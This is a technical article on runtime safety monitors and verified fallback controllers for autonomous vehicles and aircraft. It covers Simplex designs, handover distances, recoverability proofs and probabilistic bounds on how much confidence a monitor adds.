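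Data about the surroundings must be trustworthy as well. In the baler example, the map determines whether level c is enough. If the satellite signal disappears, the position is unknown, the condition becomes false and the baler restricts itself. A wrong position, or an old map that does not show a playground, is more dangerous because it can make the condition true when the baler is beside one. The 2015 paper says that this mechanism would itself have to be safe, and assumes for the example that it is. Reich and colleagues require a monitor to meet the level of rigour set for the hazard it guards against, which for their platoon is the strictest level in the car industry's safety standard. Few maps or weather services would meet that level today.

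### Changing guarantees while moving

When a farmer connects a baler to a parked tractor, the software has plenty of time to compare certificates and can prompt the farmer to confirm something it cannot measure. Cars approaching a junction have to compare certificates in seconds, without stopping or getting help from their passengers.

Even after a group has formed, moving to a lower guarantee takes time, as it did for the car with a failed laser sensor. When the leading truck's wheel sensors fail, the follower needs about 1.2 m more gap. If the follower slows down by half a metre per second, opening that gap takes about two and a half seconds. Until then, the trucks are closer together than the lower guarantee allows, and the higher one no longer holds. The designers could always leave the extra 1.2 m, but the platoon would then save less fuel. Braking harder would open the gap sooner, but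 might surprise the driver behind.

A system can delay a planned change, such as a robot joining a group, until the change is safe. AMAR, a framework presented at the SEAMS 2026 conference on self-adaptive systems, monitors a group of robots during a mission to find states in which it is safe to change the system. In the evaluation, it reliably enforced the required safety properties. A sensor can fail at any time, however, so the certificate needs enough margin to cover the transition.

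### Cooperation that nobody planned

Every ConSert is based on a hazard analysis of a particular kind of cooperation. The baler's manufacturer doesn't need to know which tractor the farmer will use, but it must have analysed the hazards of a baler controlling a tractor. Suppose two farmers' balers share a field and exchange swath measurements. Each baler might satisfy all its demands while both head for the same swath from opposite ends. If nobody analysed that hazard, neither certificate has a condition that covers it.

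Mirzaei and colleagues reassemble arguments automatically, which allows more combinations, but only of known services for a known purpose. To handle a new purpose, the machines would have to identify its hazards themselves. Schneider and colleagues avoid this by requiring one system to deliberately organise each cooperation, so that the system's manufacturer has had a chance to analyse the cooperation. The two balers could then share a field safely only after some company had designed and certified an application for that purpose.

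## Handing control to a verified fallback

When a monitor raises an alarm or a ConSert loses its best guarantee, the system still has to keep the vehicle safe. In the Simplex design, a monitor determines whether a capable but unverified main controller, such as a large neural network, may keep control. If not, a switch blocks the main controller's commands and passes on those of the verified fallback controller, which often just stops the vehicle.

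Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Crenshaw (2008) describes it more generally as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

A sorting program can run a fast, unverified algorithm, check the result, and fall back on a slow, verified one if the result is wrong. A wrong result does no harm because the program can discard it. A car cannot undo a collision, so its monitor has to act on what might happen next.

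### What must be proved

Without a fallback, a manufacturer would have to show that the neural network always drives safely. Bansal and colleagues note that methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to the large networks that drive cars. In a Simplex design, the safety argument instead depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The manufacturer can retrain the network without redoing that argument, as long as partitioning stops the network from interfering with the other three parts.

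A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the car safe from that state onward. At each check, the monitor leaves the network in control only if the car will still be in a recoverable state when the fallback could take over after the next check. If the car starts in a recoverable state and the monitor applies this rule correctly at every check, the fallback can always keep the car safe, whatever the network does.

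For this to work, engineers have to prove that:

- the monitor recognises danger in time, even if the main controller does the worst thing it can;
- the switch transfers control within a known delay, even if the main controller has crashed;
- the fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over, such as the middle of a swerve;
- the main controller gets control back only when that is safe.

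In aviation guidance published by NASA, Brat and Pai likewise make separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and their integration. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that the safety case must examine everything the parts share, including sensors, power, processors and memory.

### How early the handover must begin

The example car needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, including half a second of reaction time. Suppose the monitor checks the distance to the obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and switching to the fallback takes another 0.1 seconds. If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge at one check, the car travels 2 m before the next check and 2 m more during the switch. The monitor must therefore start the switch if the obstacle is within 47.3 m at any check.

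This assumes a constant speed, but the main controller might be accelerating the car when the alarm comes. At 2 m/s², the car would be travelling at 20.4 m/s when the fallback took over, and the handover distance would rise to 48.9 m. If each check also takes up to 0.1 seconds to compute, the car needs about 2 m more.

Sensor error increases the distance further. If readings can be 10% too high, a reading of 52.1 m could mean a true distance of 47.3 m. The table shows the effect at a constant 20 m/s for an obstacle that comes into range at 60 m. The last column assumes that the sensor happens to be accurate.

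| Possible overestimate | Hand over at a reading of | Time the main controller has to respond first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 m | 0.63 s |
| 5% | 49.7 m | 0.52 s |
| 10% | 52.1 m | 0.40 s |
| 25% | 59.2 m | 0.04 s |

As long as the monitor allows for the error, the car stays safe, but the main controller has less chance to handle the obstacle itself. With a possible error of 25%, the fallback would stop the car for almost every obstacle. Errors in speed matter more than errors in distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the car is travelling at 21 m/s but measures 20 m/s, it needs another 4.1 m to stop, compared with 2.4 m for a 5% error in distance.

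Returning control to the network also requires a margin. Suppose the handover begins at exactly 47.3 m and the fallback brakes as planned. When the car has slowed to just under 3 m/s, with 2.7 m left, it again has enough room to pass the monitor's test. If the monitor then returned control and the network still had not detected the obstacle, the network would accelerate the car and trigger another alarm. This cycle would repeat, and the car would jerk towards the obstacle.

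### Proving recovery automatically

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, use software to prove that a fallback always recovers. They define four levels of risk. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the levels depend on its stopping distance plus three, two or one seconds of travel. At 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 6.25 m, which gives these levels:

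| Level | Distance to the crossing | What is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | At least 36.25 m | Main controller |
| Safe | 26.25 to 36.25 m | Fallback |
| Unsafe | 16.25 to 26.25 m | Fallback |
| Bad | Less than 16.25 m | Other mechanisms, such as an emergency brake |

The fallback takes over at "safe" and must return the car to "safer" within a set time, without ever letting it become "bad". Designers can prevent repeated switching by setting the level for returning control well above the level for taking it.

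Nigam and Talcott show that proving a single recovery is enough to prove this for an endless journey. The monitor must also check often enough that the car cannot pass through "bad" between checks or skip the level that triggers the fallback. The software then searches all the permitted speeds, distances and accelerations at once for a counterexample, and the proof is complete if none exists.

With checks every 0.1 seconds, the first attempt failed because the software found a counterexample in which the car was moving very slowly, about half a metre from the crossing. At such low speeds, the four levels are only centimetres apart. Nigam and Talcott changed the definition so that a very slow or very distant car also counts as "safer". The software then proved recovery within five checks, or half a second, and found a counterexample to recovery within four.

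One example shows why the fifth check matters. A car travelling at 10 m/s brakes fully when it is 26.25 m from the crossing. After 0.4 seconds it is 22.9 m away, but it must be at least 23.3 m away to count as "safer". After 0.5 seconds it is 22.25 m away and the required distance has dropped to 20.25 m, so it qualifies.

With a more cautious fallback, the software still proved recovery within half a second when the sensor's estimate of the pedestrian's position could be wrong by 10% or 12.5% of the distance. It could not do so for errors of 33% or 50%.

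Following another vehicle was harder. The software proved recovery within 0.2 seconds if the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 2 m/s². For 5 m/s², it needed a fallback that always brakes as hard as possible, and the proof that checking every 0.1 seconds is often enough did not finish within an hour. The guarantee matters most in an emergency stop, at 8 m/s², and the proof did not finish for that case either.

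### Letting the fallback and the main controller cooperate

Bansal and colleagues introduced Synergistic Simplex in 2026 to avoid some of the unnecessary stops in the earlier design, which used a laser-based detector. The new design lets the learned layer and the safety layer exchange information.

When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action violates, such as the location of a missed obstacle. The learned layer can then propose another plan. If that plan also fails the check, the fallback takes over. The original guarantee still holds because the safety layer checks every plan before the car follows it.

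Information from the learned layer is riskier to use because it could cause errors in the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues allow it only from functions that are independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither uses the other's output. Lane detection qualifies, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a fault there could make both layers miss the same obstacle.

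When it has lane information, the safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, using a learned driving system that they had made unable to detect a parked obstacle. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
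|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier design | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car did not complete the route with either safety design, because the test ended once the car stopped. The learned system in this simulator also could not accept constraints from the safety layer. In a second simulator, where the planner could accept them, the car got past the obstacle and completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both kinds of communication together.

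The proofs cover only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and assume that the sensors work. They also exclude cases where lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. In those cases, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the safety layer may ignore an obstacle that it wrongly places in another lane.

The extra risk from Synergistic Simplex can be large under Bansal and colleagues' formulas, although they call it marginal. Suppose that a lane error alone misleads the planner 20% of the time, a missed obstacle misleads it 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. If both errors occur, the chance of system failure is 20% with the earlier design, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no safety layer. Lane and obstacle detection also use the same sensor data, so glare might affect both at once.

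### Monitoring the whole mission

A car can avoid every collision and still skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the monitor to cover these failures. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

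They compared six configurations in a simulator, with 108 runs each, after adding faults to the commands from the mission planner.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance software | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
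| Simplex for vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction of vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current mission state detected many faults, but it often reacted too late, so no more missions were completed than without a monitor. The new monitor did better because it uses prediction. It completed 52% of missions when looking one step ahead and 72% when looking four steps ahead, but looking four steps ahead also made it reject 8% of feasible commands in runs without faults. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the new monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%.

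The fallback had taken over in all 30 of the new monitor's failed runs, and 24 of those runs included a failure of vehicle safety. Only nine involved late or missing detection. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness is the fallback's ability to recover, especially in dense traffic. They did not prove which states it can recover from, so the system lacks the guarantee that a verified fallback would provide.

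### Sensors that fail together

A monitor that shares sensors with the main controller can miss the same dangers as the controller. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the learned layer used a camera and a laser scanner, and the safety layer relied on the laser scanner. If dirt hides part of the road from the laser, the safety layer cannot correct the learned layer's mistakes there. Bansal and colleagues leave sensor failures to other methods.

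Designers could treat missing data as an alarm, which would catch a dead sensor but not one that wrongly reports an empty road. Alternatively, they could give the monitor its own radar, but that radar would have its own range and errors, so engineers would have to recalculate the handover distance.

Even if the monitor detects a sensor failure, the fallback may need the same sensor, which is one reason to keep the fallback simple. A controller that steers to the roadside must locate the roadside first, but one that brakes in a straight line can work without a camera.

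### When the fallback makes things worse

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. Bansal and colleagues offer two partial solutions: requesting another plan from the learned layer, or releasing the throttle instead of braking.

American Airlines Flight 903, the A300 whose displays went blank in May 1997, shows how a protective action can fail. The aircraft was descending towards Miami, and the pilots believed the autothrottle would hold their speed at 210 knots. The autothrottle was not engaged when they levelled off at 16,000 feet, so the aircraft slowed to about 170 knots and stalled. Aviation Safety Network records that it banked to 56 degrees and oscillated for about 34 seconds before the crew recovered at around 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured.

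The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) describes a reset of an aircraft's cockpit displays. The reset was meant to protect pilots from false readings while the display computers tested for several seconds whether the data was reliable. The captain said the displays were lost for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest."

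The NTSB attributed the 1997 accident to the crew's failure to maintain speed and their incorrect recovery from the stall, with their use of the autothrottle as a contributing factor. The reset did not cause the upset, but it made sense only in normal conditions. In level flight, a roll rate high enough to trigger the reset would probably be a false reading, and losing the main displays for a few seconds would probably do little harm. In an upset, the reading may be true, and losing the displays is dangerous. A fallback must be safe in the states that trigger it, which may be very different from normal operation.

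Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first reported reset during an upset. The NTSB recommended changing the software so it would not reset the displays in an upset. Until then, it wanted airlines to warn crews that the displays might go blank and to be ready to use the standby instruments.

Rushby cites the flight as a case where the response may have been more hazardous than the fault. He recommends choosing responses at the level of the whole system, using a model that includes its safety requirements. Such a model could show that resetting the displays is reasonable for the display computer but dangerous for an aircraft in an upset. He adds that the system needs to diagnose a fault only precisely enough to choose a response. A jet engine has only four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge the fire extinguisher.

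### Fallbacks that conflict

If each module has its own fallback, two may take over at once. Suppose the example car's perception fallback brakes at 6 m/s², while its planning fallback steers to the roadside. Engineers may have verified each fallback assuming it can use all the tyres' grip, but braking and steering share that grip. If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total and steering uses 3 m/s² sideways, only about 5.2 m/s² is left for braking. The braking distance from 20 m/s rises from 33.3 m to 38.5 m, so the car can't stop before the obstacle if the handover begins at 47.3 m.

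*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a system blends two controllers' commands, the commands can cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average is straight ahead. A safety filter instead changes the main controller's command as little as possible to satisfy every safety constraint, but if the constraints conflict, there may be no command that satisfies them all.

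Jäger and colleagues verify several fallbacks for one vehicle and let a decision module choose among them. Before operation, they calculate which states each fallback can recover from under different conditions. During operation, the module combines the results that apply to the current conditions. The main controller can therefore operate for longer than it could under one worst-case limit, and the module can choose the fallback that recovers fastest.

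Switching between fallbacks can cause instability, even if each is stable alone. Designers can use two methods from control theory to address this. They can show that a measure of the remaining error falls at every switch, or make each controller run for a minimum time before the next switch. Jäger and colleagues tested their design in simulation and on a real robot that followed a path. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was driving. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

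All these fallbacks do the same job for the same robot, but when different suppliers provide fallbacks for perception, planning and braking, someone has to decide which one takes priority. The car's manufacturer could let each module report only which of its guarantees still hold, as in a ConSert, and have one decision module choose a response for the whole car. The suppliers could then certify their modules separately, but the manufacturer would have to verify the car's fallbacks under every combination of reduced guarantees in which they might take over.

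## How much confidence a monitor adds

A fallback controller helps only if the monitor activates it in time, and the situations that the main controller mishandles are often the ones that the monitor misses. Suppose a car's main controller mishandles one in a thousand of the situations it meets, and its monitor misses one dangerous situation in a hundred. If these failures were independent, the car would crash in one situation in 100,000. If they tend to happen together, it would crash more often.

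### When the same situations are hard for both

In this invented example, low sun dazzles the sensors of both the controller and the monitor.

| Conditions | Share of situations | Controller fails | Monitor fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The overall failure rates are still one in a thousand and one in a hundred, but both fail together in about one situation in 4,000. That is 25 times the rate you get by multiplying the two overall rates, even though the two fail independently within each row.

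Littlewood and Miller's 1989 model of software diversity expresses this as

P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B).

Here *p*A and *p*B are the overall failure probabilities, and *θ*A and *θ*B are the difficulties of a situation, meaning each program's chance of failing in it. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both programs. In the example it is about 0.00024, nearly all of the total. It would be negative if each program tended to do well in the situations that were hard for the other, which is what designers hope for when they give a monitor different sensors.

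The formula explains the problem but seldom solves it, because nobody knows the covariance beforehand. Measuring it means counting how often both programs fail together, a rare event that engineers were trying to avoid measuring. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the monitor.

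### The chance that a monitor is perfect

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would have believed it was free of faults, and it was allowed to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so assessors might reasonably have believed it had no design faults.

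Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let *p*A be the probability that the controller fails in a randomly chosen situation, and let *p*B now be the probability that the monitor is not perfect. The bound then takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if the controller fails and the monitor misses the failure.
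2. A perfect monitor never misses one, so the monitor must be imperfect.
3. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that the controller fails and the monitor is imperfect.
4. Whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on the situation. If *p*A and *p*B are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect does not change the chance that the controller fails next time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

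The result is

P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

With *p*A = 10⁻³ and *p*B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Careless multiplication gave the same figure, but here the 10⁻² means that assessors are 99% sure the monitor never misses a dangerous failure. The monitor in the table was certain to miss some, so its *p*B is 1 and the bound is the controller's failure rate.

The bound is cautious in one respect, because it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure. It also depends on several assumptions:

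- The monitor checks the right property, so that a violation of the property and a dangerous failure are the same thing.
- The controller and monitor share nothing that could defeat both, such as a sensor.
- Whatever responds to the alarm works, including the switch and the fallback.
- The figure for the controller comes from situations like those it will meet in service.

For a controller that works continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace *p*A with a failure rate per hour, and the argument is otherwise the same.

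### Uncertainty about both numbers

Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the controller fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and then trust the monitor less as well.

Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the task well or badly. The two numbers would be 0.0002 and 0.002 if they understood it well, and 0.0018 and 0.018 if they understood it badly. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64% higher than the product of the averages.

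Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared fault defeats both channels. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B,

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared fault. With *C* = 10⁻⁵ and the earlier numbers, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both estimates to 10⁻⁴ would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ on claims about shared faults, so *C* can easily become the largest term.

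They are more optimistic about monitors than about pairs of shutdown systems. A simple check taken from the safety case has little in common with a complex controller, so they expect good design can make the shared term small. In a driverless car, this would require giving the monitor its own reliable sensors.

Another approach, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, gives a level of confidence instead of an average. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

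All these calculations require an estimate of the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ is credible for a simple, formally verified channel, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such a probability. The estimate depends on expert judgement about proofs and reviews, whereas the controller's figure can come from thousands of tests.

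### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. If shared faults are left out, Littlewood and Rushby's formula for the total risk per hour is

*c*₁ × *F*A × *P*₁ + *c*₂ × *F*₂ × *P*₂.

The first term covers missed failures, where *c*₁ is the cost of a missed failure, *F*A is the controller's failure rate and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor can miss a failure. The second term covers needless interventions, where *c*₂ is the cost of a needless intervention, *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms and *F*₂ is how often it raises them if it can.

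Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both 1%, and a monitor with the second fault raises a false alarm every 100 hours. If a crash counts as 100 units of harm and a needless stop as 1, the monitor reduces the risk from 0.01 to 0.0002 units per hour. If a needless intervention is as bad as a crash, the risk with the monitor is 0.0101, slightly higher than without it.

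Designing a monitor to avoid false alarms can reintroduce faults shared with the system it monitors. On the Airbus A340 whose engines ran out of fuel in 2005, a separate unit monitored the fuel level and could issue a warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored this unit unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably because it had less data and might raise false alarms. The monitor therefore depended on the same faulty judgement about the main computers' health that had caused the trouble. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

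### Nearly perfect monitors

Test results can't easily support the claim that a monitor is perfect. A monitor that has passed a million tests might still fail once in a hundred million situations. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that under weak starting assumptions, confidence that a monitor is perfect may not rise no matter how many tests it passes.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore use a weaker condition. A monitor is "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failing on a demand is at most *ε*, a number small enough to make little practical difference. For example, a nuclear shutdown system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If *ε* is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system has at least a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands.

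If *p*B is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, there are two cases. A quasi-perfect monitor fails with probability at most *ε*, and so does the whole system. Otherwise, the bound assumes as before that the monitor misses every controller failure. Together these give

P(system fails) ≤ *ε*(1 − *p*B) + *p*A × *p*B.

With the earlier figures, *ε* = 10⁻⁷ barely raises the bound, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, but *ε* = 10⁻⁴ raises it more than tenfold, to 1.09 × 10⁻⁴. A failure probability that is negligible over a hundred demands may therefore be too high for a monitor that has to respond far more often.

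In return, successful tests now count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers and *ε* = 10⁻⁶. The table shows how the upper limit on the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect depends on how many programs from the same development process assessors believe are perfect.

| Tests without failure | At least 90% perfect | At least 22% perfect |
|---|---|---|
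| 1 | 10% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 74% |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.014% |

The big improvement comes only when the number of tests is well above 1/*ε*, which here is a million. Below that, most of the confidence still comes from trust in the development process.

Vague beliefs about the two numbers can also make the bound useless. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻², with *ε* = 10⁻⁷. The bound on the average failure probability is then about 0.05, because these beliefs allow a 5% chance that the controller always fails and the monitor never helps. If the assessor is also certain that *p*A is below 10⁻³ and *p*B is below 0.1, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

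### Can a learned monitor qualify?

A monitor that uses a neural network to recognise dangerous scenes will usually make some mistakes in testing. Under Littlewood and Rushby's rule, one observed failure destroys the claim of perfection, and developers must replace the channel. If they keep the monitor anyway, *p*B is 1 and the monitor does not improve the bound. The network may still prevent many crashes, but to argue for it developers then need a measured detection rate and must again account for the covariance.

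Quasi-perfection is easier to reach in principle, because it permits rare failures. But to give the results in the table, a perception network would have to fail less than about once in a million situations, in service as well as on test images.

A small network that checks a precisely defined property is a better candidate, because engineers could verify that it computes the property correctly for every permitted input, as they can for some neural barrier functions. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that an exact verification method worked on small aviation networks but becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit excludes most networks that process camera images.

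Even complete verification would show only that the monitor evaluates its property correctly. The monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 did what its designers required, but the high roll rate it checked for was a poor sign of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby argue that how well a property matches the real event varies between situations, so the match needs a reliability figure rather than a probability of perfection. This applies especially to learned monitors, because engineers mostly use them for events that nobody can define exactly, such as a pedestrian being about to step into the road.

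### A safer controller in a less safe car

An imperfect monitor's detection rate depends on which mistakes the controller makes. Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards and the monitor deals with 90% of them, so 10 lead to crashes. After further training, the controller creates 50 hazards, but a larger share of them are hard for the monitor to handle. The monitor now deals with only 70%, and crashes rise by 50%, to 15.

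Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The monitor, which was the same for all five, used a laser scanner and conventional software to brake for obstacles. At each stage, the network drove in 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 starting points in four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each.

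The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This tested the monitor on exactly the hazards the controller had created. The table compares C2 with C5, the version that crashed least often without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: C2 | C5 | Crashes prevented by monitor: C2 | C5 | Crashes per km with monitor: C2 | C5 |
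|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but when both had the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often. The 4% difference in default traffic could be chance, but the difference was in the same direction at every traffic level. An engineer who measured the monitor's success rate with C2 and assumed it also applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, when the actual figure was 0.174.

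The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the controller, and C5 was safer than C1 with or without it. Training therefore helped overall, but one stretch of it did harm. The cars were very immature, crashing every few kilometres, and the tests left out crashes that a monitor might cause by braking needlessly. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

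Direct follow-ups with better controllers seem scarce. The nearest later test, in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), varied the vehicle's mass and braking force. With the safety shield unchanged, collisions occurred mainly in heavy vehicles and those with weak brakes. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions but made it intervene more often when the brakes were weak. Further training helped the controller reach its goal more often in some configurations. Engineers know which number in the shield to correct when a vehicle's mass or brakes change, but they may not know what kinds of mistakes a controller makes after more training.

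These results limit the advantage of Simplex designs, which is that a manufacturer can retrain the main controller without redoing the safety argument. That advantage holds if engineers have proved that the monitor acts in time whatever the controller does. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that if engineers have only measured how often the monitor succeeds, they must assess the controller and monitor together after every change.

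*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers measures for such a joint assessment. Safety gain compares the system with and without its monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost reflects needless interventions. In the example with 100 hazards, counting each crash as one, retraining reduces the safety gain from 90 to 35 and raises the residual hazard from 10 to 15. The monitor's lower detection rate alone would not show whether the car had become less safe.

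### Combining several doubtful assumptions

The monitor described so far only raises an alarm. Ruchkin and colleagues propose using a confidence monitor for each assumption of a safety proof and combining the monitors' probability estimates into a single figure for the whole proof.

One example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof always assumes that the vehicle started in a state the proof covers, moves as modelled, and measures the pipeline's position accurately. The other assumptions depend on whether the vehicle has detected an obstacle. If it has, the proof also assumes that the obstacle is real and the measured distance is about right. If it hasn't, the proof assumes that the vehicle has not missed one. Requiring every assumption all the time would make the combined confidence needlessly low.

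The estimates cannot simply be multiplied because, much as with failure probabilities, the assumptions may not be independent. If two independent assumptions each hold with 90% probability, both hold with 81% probability. That figure rises to 90% if they always fail together, as they might when murky water blurs the sonar image, and falls to 80% if they never do. The range widens with more assumptions.

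Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn the idea into a working method:

1. Verify the system and write down a logical formula for the assumptions that make it safe.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that an assumption really does hold about 80% of the time when its monitor gives 80%.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function suited to the formula.

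Several functions were tested on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions. In one, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill in time. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to keep the right distance from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam.

The table gives two scores for each. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overconfidence is the largest amount, across ten bands of predictions, by which the stated confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safety. A negative value means the monitor was too cautious in every band.

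| Method | Hill car: ranking | Hill car: overconfidence | Underwater: ranking | Underwater: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Combining the monitors improved the ranking in every case. Unlike logistic regression and Bayesian updating, the product needs no data about how the monitors behave together, so different suppliers could develop and calibrate them separately. Bayesian updating was by far the best at ranking in the underwater case, but it was badly overconfident about the hill car.

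The researchers then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This removed the product's overconfidence in the underwater case but barely changed it for the hill car. One of the hill car's monitors became more cautious on average but less so when it was at least 90% confident, which is when a vehicle would rely most on its predictions.

The theory also permits a large gap between the combined confidence and the true probability that the assumptions hold. If each monitor's estimate is off by at most 0.1, a product of 0.9 guarantees only a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 probability that both assumptions hold, and even this requires some independence between them. The proofs of these error limits cover only two assumptions, fewer than the underwater vehicle in the original proposal has. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final judgment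 on safety. A combined confidence of 80% or 90% can justify switching to a fallback, but it is far too coarse to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

### What testing alone would cost

Engineers can avoid all these questions about dependence by measuring the controller and monitor as one system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models accidents this way, with a single failure rate for the driving software and its monitor. Engineers still have to establish that rate, and the paper notes that demonstrating even 10⁻⁶ for driving software may be very challenging.

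Levy and Perl propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of conditions, and that developers then show by sampling that a system meets the target. The method treats the system as a black box, so it works on networks too large to verify. Their example is the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence.

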